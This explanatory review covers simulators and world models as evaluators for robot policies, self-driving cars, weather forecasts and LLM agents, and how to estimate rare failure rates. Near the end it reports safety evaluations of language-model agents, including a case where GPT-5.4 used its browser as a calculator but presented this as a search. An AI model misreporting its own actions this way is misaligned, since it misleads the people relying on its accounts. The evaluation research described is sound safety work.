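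*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, describes a learned simulator that ranked versions of a robot policy well but underestimated their success rates. The team adapted the video model Veo to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would see after each movement. They ran eight versions of the policy in it on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and compared the results with real trials. The predicted and real success rates had a strong linear relationship.

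The team also tested unfamiliar situations. They edited the opening image to add a new background, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, then built the same scenes in reality. For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the model correctly predicted that the toys would hurt performance least and an unfamiliar object most, with a new background in between. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with real success rates. Policies were harder to compare on unfamiliar objects because they all did badly.

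The generated videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a more familiar banana instead. In scenes edited to include hazards, the team found potentially unsafe behaviour that they then reproduced on the real robot. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the model predicts failures correctly.

The model with the most realistic video may not be the most trustworthy evaluator. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked which measures of video quality identify good evaluators. They sampled 324,000 short generated segments from more than 100 teams' entries to a public challenge and chained 20 to 30 of them into each full episode. People then scored whether each episode had the same outcome as the real robot's run and how faithful it was.

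Object consistency in the video correlated with the human scores at 0.88, but background consistency correlated at −0.45, because a frozen image has a perfectly consistent background and doesn't respond to the robot's actions. The paper's reported 14.9% improvement for its own model is in an average of six video measures, so it doesn't directly measure ranking. On four real tasks, the challenge's baseline models often overestimated policies' success rates, while GigaWorld-1's predictions were closer to the real rates.

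### Why a missed grasp can look like a success

One common reason a learned simulator overestimates a policy's success is that most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations, in which the object nearly always rises after the gripper closes and lifts. A model can fit such data well by predicting that the object will rise even if the fingers close beside it. Demonstrators rarely miss a grasp, but a weak policy often does, and the model can then predict success where the policy would fail.

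This bias depends on how often a policy fails, because the model adds to a policy's score only by turning failures into successes. If it does this to one failure in five, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time scores 92%, and one that succeeds 40% of the time scores 52%. The gap shrinks from 50 points to 40, but the ranking stays the same. The ranking may change if the policies fail in different ways. Suppose one policy succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise goes to the wrong object, which the model predicts correctly. Another succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise narrowly misses its grasp, and the model turns half of those misses into successes. The second policy then scores 80%, higher than the first policy's 70%.

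In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the bias without collecting failures. They changed where recorded arm movements ended, so that some grasps would miss, and had their video model generate the results. There was no real video for comparison, but people can spot defects such as an untouched object floating upwards. They trained a second model on human labels of such defects and used its scores as a reward for the video model. In 160 test cases with altered movements, the share of videos with faulty interactions fell from 48% to 6%.

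They then compared the finished model with an earlier one, Ctrl-World, on 240 episodes from four policies in RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of two-armed robots. The policies actually succeeded in 96 episodes and failed in the other 144.

| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Failures shown as successes | 26 | 12 |
| Successes shown as failures | 13 | 11 |
| Total predicted successes (really 96) | 109 | 97 |
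| Average error in success rates, in points | 12.9 | 7.1 |
| Rank correlation | 0.850 | 0.937 |

DreamTrue was wrong about 23 individual episodes, but its total was nearly perfect because its two kinds of error almost cancelled out. The two models differ in more than the training on altered movements, so the lower error can't be attributed entirely to that training.

In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to a model that had also learned from videos of human hands. They altered recorded actions, for example by reopening the gripper after it had closed, and rewarded the model for videos that followed the altered actions and looked physically plausible. To measure how well a model follows actions, they estimated the actions from its videos and compared them with the commands. Their model's error was 0.328 on successful runs and 0.336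 on failed ones, compared with 0.445 and 0.712 for OSCAR, one of the earlier models they tested.

Six robot policies were each evaluated on the same 90 real-world sessions, 540 runs in all, and GPT-5 judged success from the generated videos. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.983. With only six policies, a standard 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.85 to almost 1, so the correlation is strong but its exact value is uncertain.

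### Replaying actions is an easier test

Li et al. and Tu et al. both gave the model the actions the policy had taken in the original run. In closed-loop testing, as in the Gemini Robotics evaluation, the policy instead chooses its next action after seeing the model's latest images. If those images show a cup in the wrong place, the policy reaches there, and the simulated run diverges from the real one.

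Replay prevents this drift. The recorded actions may also reveal the outcome, since a robot that misses a grasp may go back and try again. Replay therefore tests whether the model can show the result of known actions, but a new policy has no recorded actions to replay.

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested five policies on 20 RoboTwin tasks. It ran each policy 50 times per task in the simulator, then ran the policies in closed loop inside seven world models from matching starting scenes. It also repeated the RoboTwin runs to measure how much results vary by chance. The success rates in the two sets of RoboTwin runs had an average correlation of 0.942 across the five policies. The corresponding correlation with RoboTwin was 0.597 for the best world model, DW05, and ranged from −0.307 to 0.260 for the other six.

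Both studies tested Ctrl-World. The correlation between its predicted success rates and RoboTwin's was 0.860 in the replay test but 0.173 in the closed-loop one. Closed-loop drift may explain some of the difference, but the studies also calculated the correlation differently. Li and colleagues pooled 24 combinations of task, policy and visual setting, so a model could score well partly by predicting which tasks are hard. Zhang and colleagues compared policies within each task, which is closer to the owner's problem. The studies also used different policies and versions of the model, so we can't tell from these two figures how much each factor contributed.

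### Does the model show how a policy fails?

Zhang and colleagues also had experts label every failure as either a planning failure, such as going for the wrong object, or an execution failure, such as dropping the correct object. The labels also recorded the stage of the task at which the run went wrong.

The models' frequencies for the two kinds of failure were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, compared with 6 points between repeated runs in RoboTwin. The models were even worse at showing which policies fail at which stage. DW05, the best at predicting success rates, had a correlation of only 0.052 on this measure, compared with 0.903 for repeated runs. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed to grasp the smallest block in 66% of runs and failed while placing a block in 16%. In DreamDojo, these figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on DreamDojo would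 work on placing instead of grasping, which was the main problem.

The last part of the benchmark covers small changes to a scene that make a policy stop working. Zhang and colleagues moved, turned or resized one object in steps and picked 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions with sharply different success rates. In one pair, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted that success would rise, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 points.

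Across all pairs and models, 95% of the predicted changes were too small. The researchers chose steep changes, so a model that responds weakly to every change would do badly here even if accurate elsewhere. But the models often got the direction wrong too. Even the best model for each kind of change got the direction right only 69% of the time for position, 59% for orientation and 76% for size.

These errors can also make a policy look worse than it is. On LIBERO, the simulator used in several of the earlier experiments on updating policies, turning a book by another 10 degrees lowered one policy's success rate from 100% to 70%. Three models predicted 0% in both positions. Training on failures might not help in such cases, because a model can make a good policy fail by blurring or losing the object the policy is reaching for. A model that predicts the same result everywhere, whether success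 or failure, can't show the effect of turning the book. Finding out how far the book can turn before the policy becomes unreliable still requires testing the policy with the real book at different angles.

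## Can the model estimate the chance of rare events?

Suppose the left corridor's payoff of 6 leaves out a rare accident. On 1 trip in 10,000, the robot spills a load of solvent, which reduces that trip's payoff by 5,000. Spills then lower the average payoff by 0.5 per trip, from 6 to 5.5.

The spill is on-path, but it is usually missing from the recorded path. The chance that 1,000 logged trips contain no spill is

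$$0.9999^{1000}\approx 0.90.$$

A model trained on such a log has no more data on spills than on the ramp, so it will probably forecast a payoff of 6. When the log does contain a spill, it usually contains exactly one. A model that uses the log's spill frequency as its estimate then gets a rate of 1 in 1,000 and forecasts a payoff of 1, so the owner sends the robot home for a payoff of 3.

### What a clean record can rule out

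If an event has probability $p$ on each trip, $n$ independent trips will all pass without it with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the rule of three. With no events in $n$ trips, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about $3/n$.

After 1,000 clean trips, the upper bound on the spill rate is 3 in 1,000, and spills at that rate would mean an average loss of 15 per trip. Going home is the better policy if the rate is above 6 in 10,000, so the owner needs 5,000 clean trips to rule that out. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean trips.

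*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) puts the crash rate of human drivers at about one per million miles. Showing that a driving policy crashes less often than human drivers would take three million crash-free miles, and updating the policy restarts the count.

Simulated miles are much cheaper. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) writes the crash rate $\mu$ as an average over driving scenarios $x$ that occur with their natural probabilities $p(x)$:

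$$\mu=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\mathbb{I}_F(x)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{I}_F(x)$ is 1 if the scenario ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The simplest way to estimate $\mu$ is to run many scenarios and count the crashes. But estimating a rate of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 events, or a million runs.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making the event common in the simulator and then correcting for the change. If scenarios come from an altered distribution $q$ instead of $p$, then

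$$\mu=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\mathbb{I}_F(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

Suppose the robot spills its load only when a person steps out of a doorway, which happens on 1 trip in 1,000, and that the sudden braking then causes a spill one time in ten. The owner can proceed as follows:

1. Run the simulator with a person stepping out on half the trips.
2. Give each spill a weight of $0.001/0.5=0.002$.
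3. Add up the weights and divide by the number of runs.

A thousand runs produce about 50 spills, which gives an estimate of $50\times0.002/1000$, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary simulation would take about half a million runs to be as precise.

The altered runs have to include every common cause of the event. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls a failure to do this under-coverage. If half of all spills came from a sticking wheel and the altered runs almost never included one, most batches would give about half the true rate. Occasionally a batch would include a wheel spill, and its enormous weight would make the estimate far too high.

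Better sampling can fix under-coverage but not errors in the simulator. The weights correct for how often people step out, but the chance of a spill after braking still comes from the model. A log of 1,000 trips contains about one encounter with someone stepping out, so the model has almost no data on what follows. If it learned a spill chance of 1 in 1,000 when the true chance is 1 in 10, it would put the overall rate at one in a million instead of one in ten thousand. Running more simulations would only narrow the interval around that wrong estimate.

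| Simulated runs | Typical 95% interval, spills per million trips | True rate per million trips |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.72 to 1.28 | 100 |
| 10 million | 0.97 to 1.03 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 0.997 to 1.003 | 100 |

The interval covers only the error from using a limited number of runs. Published claims of accuracy can have the same limit. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* reports that deliberately dangerous traffic speeds up accident-rate estimates by several orders of magnitude with no loss of accuracy. The paper compares these estimates with those from a slower simulation of ordinary traffic, not with data from real roads.

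Importance sampling is more reliable when the original probabilities are available. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a particular question. The method alters the model to make harmful answers more likely, samples from the altered version, and reweights the answers to match the original. It can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The probabilities come from the model being tested, not from a learned simulator.

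### Searching for failures

Adversarial search looks for failures but does not estimate how often they occur. The owner starts with an ordinary simulated trip, changes some detail such as when the person steps out, and scores how close the robot comes to a spill. The search keeps the changes that bring the robot closer to a spill and repeats the process until a spill happens.

Steering tests towards failures can find ones that random testing misses. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck system in a scenario where another vehicle cuts in on a highway while noise distorts the truck's estimate of its position. Two such methods found failures, while ordinary random runs found none.

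The number of failures a search finds doesn't show how likely failure is, because twenty failures could all be versions of one accident, or each could require a one-in-a-billion coincidence. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds that such searches usually cover only a limited part of the space of possible failures.

Importance sampling and adversarial search concentrate simulation on the events for which the model had the fewest examples. Adversarial search also selects for model errors, as a planner does, but it favours errors that make the policy look bad. If the simulated person can appear from nowhere a metre in front of the robot, a search for spills is likely to find cases where this happens.

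### Storms stronger than any in the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, could learn about extreme events from milder ones. The experiment involves no policy, so it isolates the network's ability to extrapolate.

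The researchers made five versions of a training set covering 1979 to 2015 and trained five networks on each. They tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the highest hurricane category.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, but no strong cyclones | About the same |
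| Strong tropical cyclones (roughly Category 3 to 5) removed worldwide | Much too weak |
| Strong cyclones removed from the Western Pacific only | In between, for storms there |
| Strong cyclones removed from the North Atlantic only | In between, for storms there |

Removing the strong cyclones worldwide also removed a quarter of the data, but the second row shows that the smaller training set wasn't the problem.

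Hurricane Lee in 2023 is a clear example. A cyclone is stronger the lower the pressure at its centre, and Category 5 corresponds to less than 970 hectopascals in this dataset. Almost all forecasts from the networks in the first two rows reached Category 5. Forecasts from the networks trained without strong cyclones stayed above 980 hectopascals and initially showed the storm weakening. When the researchers started these networks from storms that were already strong, the forecasts again drifted back towards the intensities in the training data.

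Ordinary accuracy checks would not have revealed the problem, because these networks were about as good as the others on global weather and on weaker cyclones.

Training on strong storms from other ocean basins helped. Networks trained without Western Pacific storms still predicted that every test storm there would intensify, and for 3 of 13 storms they did about as well as networks trained on everything. Powerful storms outside the tropics had equally low central pressures but did not help, probably because different physical processes drive them. The model seems to need examples driven by the same processes, but these may come from other regions.

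Sun and colleagues warn that long runs of AI climate models may give unreliable return periods, the average times between events of a given size. They infer this from tests of individual storm forecasts and did not test frequencies. The inference is plausible, because a model that weakens every storm beyond its training range will produce too few storms that strong.

Newer models forecast cyclones well when they have suitable data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three recent models on 178 cyclones and found that the operational ones improved forecasts in several respects. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model trained on both general weather data and a dedicated cyclone database. Its intensity forecasts beat those of specialised models. These results are consistent with the earlier experiment, which deliberately withheld the strong storms.

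For storms without precedent, Sun and colleagues suggest generating the events with a physics-based model and using a fast AI model to predict which runs are heading towards an extreme and should get more computing time. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) pairs an AI emulator with a physics-based climate model for this purpose. A wrong prediction wastes computing time, but the physics-based model still determines how the storm develops.

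### Crash rates in simulated traffic

Driving simulators can give very different estimates of how often rare events happen. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) tested the same driving policy in two simulators, with five million short runs in each. The policy had no accidents in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, and 276 in a simulator fitted to recorded driving.

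The SUMO runs had no accidents, which by the rule of three puts the accident rate below 6 in 10 million. The other simulator's estimate is about 550 in 10 million, so at least one of the two is wrong. SUMO's vehicles follow hand-written rules meant to avoid accidents, which makes the lack of accidents weak evidence about the policy. The other simulator's estimate isn't a measurement of real traffic either.

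A learned simulator can also err in the other direction. Yan and colleagues trained a neural network on recorded traffic at a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. It reproduced normal driving well, but on its own it produced far too many crashes, because the recordings contained so few dangerous moments. They added two components to the simulator, which they call NeuralNDE:

- A safety network adjusts the vehicles' movements when the main network predicts a collision.
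- A "conflict critic" lets some predicted collisions go ahead, with a separate probability for each type of crash.

They set these probabilities by trial and error. If letting 10% of collisions through produces five times the real crash rate, they let through 2% on the next attempt. They then adjust the separate probabilities to match the real mix of crash types.

The finished simulator had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. The match shows that the calibration worked, but it isn't evidence that the model can predict an unknown crash rate, because the real rate was an input. Crash severity and near misses are better tests because the procedure did not tune them directly. Yan and colleagues report that these also resembled the real data.

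Calibration is less circular when the goal is to test a new driving policy. The crash rate among human drivers is known, and the tester wants to estimate how often the new policy would crash among them. But Yan and colleagues point out that people may drive differently around an automated car. The new policy may also cause situations that human drivers rarely cause.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) instead calibrates the causes of crashes, using Michigan crash data from 2016 to 2021 to set how often simulated drivers make particular errors. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) states a simplifying assumption behind this approach, that doubling how often drivers make an error doubles the number of crashes it causes.

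### A realistic elephant

A simulator can produce a rare scene without giving the probability of that scene. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a driving simulator built on Genie 3, whose broad pretraining helps it depict things that Waymo's cars have never encountered, including a tornado, an elephant and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. Engineers can change the weather, the road layout, other vehicles and the car's own actions. The model generates camera images and lidar, the laser measurements of distance that the cars use.

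To turn such scenes into a failure rate, we would need two further quantities for each:

$$\Pr(\text{failure})=\sum_{\text{scenes}}\Pr(\text{scene})\times\Pr(\text{failure}\mid\text{scene}).$$

Waymo's examples show that the model can generate the scenes. They don't include estimates of how often the scenes occur, or a comparison between simulated and real failure rates in those scenes.

Real driving data can put an upper bound on the first quantity. Waymo's cars had covered nearly 200 million miles without a driver, so if they had never encountered an elephant, the rule of three would put the rate below about 1.5 per 100 million miles in similar places. Estimating the second quantity requires the simulated elephant, and the car's response to it, to be realistic in the ways that affect whether they collide.

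### Language-model agents with simulated tools

Language models increasingly act as agents that use tools such as email, databases and code editors. Developers can't safely run an untested agent on a real database, so they often use a second language model, the world model, to simulate the tools.

*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan et al., 2024) used ToolEmu, an early system of this kind, to test agents on 144 cases with 36 sets of high-stakes tools. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures it found would be valid real-world failures. Even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. But the researchers chose the cases for their danger, so this figure doesn't estimate how often an agent would fail in everyday use.

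Simulated tools are still unreliable when an action changes the system's state. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the exact state of a simulated system, a tool call and the tool's code, and asked for the result. When the state should have stayed the same, the models got it right 97% to 100% of the time. When one or two entries should have changed, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced the right state 22% of the time, although its message to the agent was right 80% of the time. With seven or more changes, its accuracy on the state fell to 4%. The models ran without extended reasoning, and newer ones may do better. An agent can therefore receive a correct confirmation while the simulated state is wrong. Many serious failures, such as deleting the wrong files, involve changes to the state.

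*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that reported rates of unsafe behaviour are consistently higher in tests with more realistic environments than in less realistic tests of similar risks. A low failure rate with crude simulated tools is therefore weak evidence of safety.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often an unreleased model would misbehave after release. They took recent ChatGPT conversations, replaced the last reply with one from the unreleased model, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI compared the forecasts with what happened after release, and the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

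The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting "calculator hacking", where the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that it would misbehave as often as the previous model, though they were better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half.

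Rarer behaviour is even harder to estimate. If a behaviour never appears in about 700,000 sampled replies, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its rate of roughly 1 in 230,000. Auditors also have to recognise a new kind of misbehaviour when it appears. Williams and colleagues assumed this takes ten examples, which raised their detection threshold to about 1 in 35,000. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, yet would occur about 100 times in a billion real ones.

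For coding agents, Williams and colleagues improved the simulated tools by giving the language model that simulated them the original code, a database of past tool responses, read-only access to network services and a record of the original session. Another model was shown a real and a simulated session and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

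However, the record of the original session is less useful when the new agent takes a very different path, which is where an unfamiliar failure is most likely. Similarly, OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that forecasts based on old public chats were least accurate where current use differed most from those chats, especially for technical and agentic misbehaviour.

### Finding failures and checking them in reality

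A simulator can be useful without accurate probabilities. If it produces a list of possible failures and someone checks each in reality, a false alarm wastes only the time spent checking it. For ToolEmu, reviewers estimated that about two thirds of the failures on such a list would be real, which would make the list well worth having.

The checks can also help measure how often a failure happens. Suppose a search in the simulator suggests that the delivery robot spills its load when someone steps out of a doorway. The owner fills the containers with water, stages the encounter 100 times and sees about 10 spills. A corridor camera shows that people step out on 1 trip in 1,000. Multiplying these two real measurements gives a spill rate of about 1 in 10,000 trips, without using any probability from the simulator. If the camera's figure is reliable, it would take more than 100,000 ordinary trips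 to get an equally precise estimate.

Some failures are too dangerous to stage in full. For software agents, *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) proposes moving selected scenarios from the simulator to test versions of real applications, and then to limited real work where a person approves any consequential action.

This approach misses failures that are not on the list. The networks trained without strong cyclones gave no warning that they were missing these storms, and a simulator that tends to turn failures into successes would likewise hide some of the robot's spills. The measured rate of 1 in 10,000 covers only spills caused by people stepping out. If the simulator's wheels never stick, searching it won't find the spills that sticking wheels cause, and the owner can bound their rate only by counting real trips.
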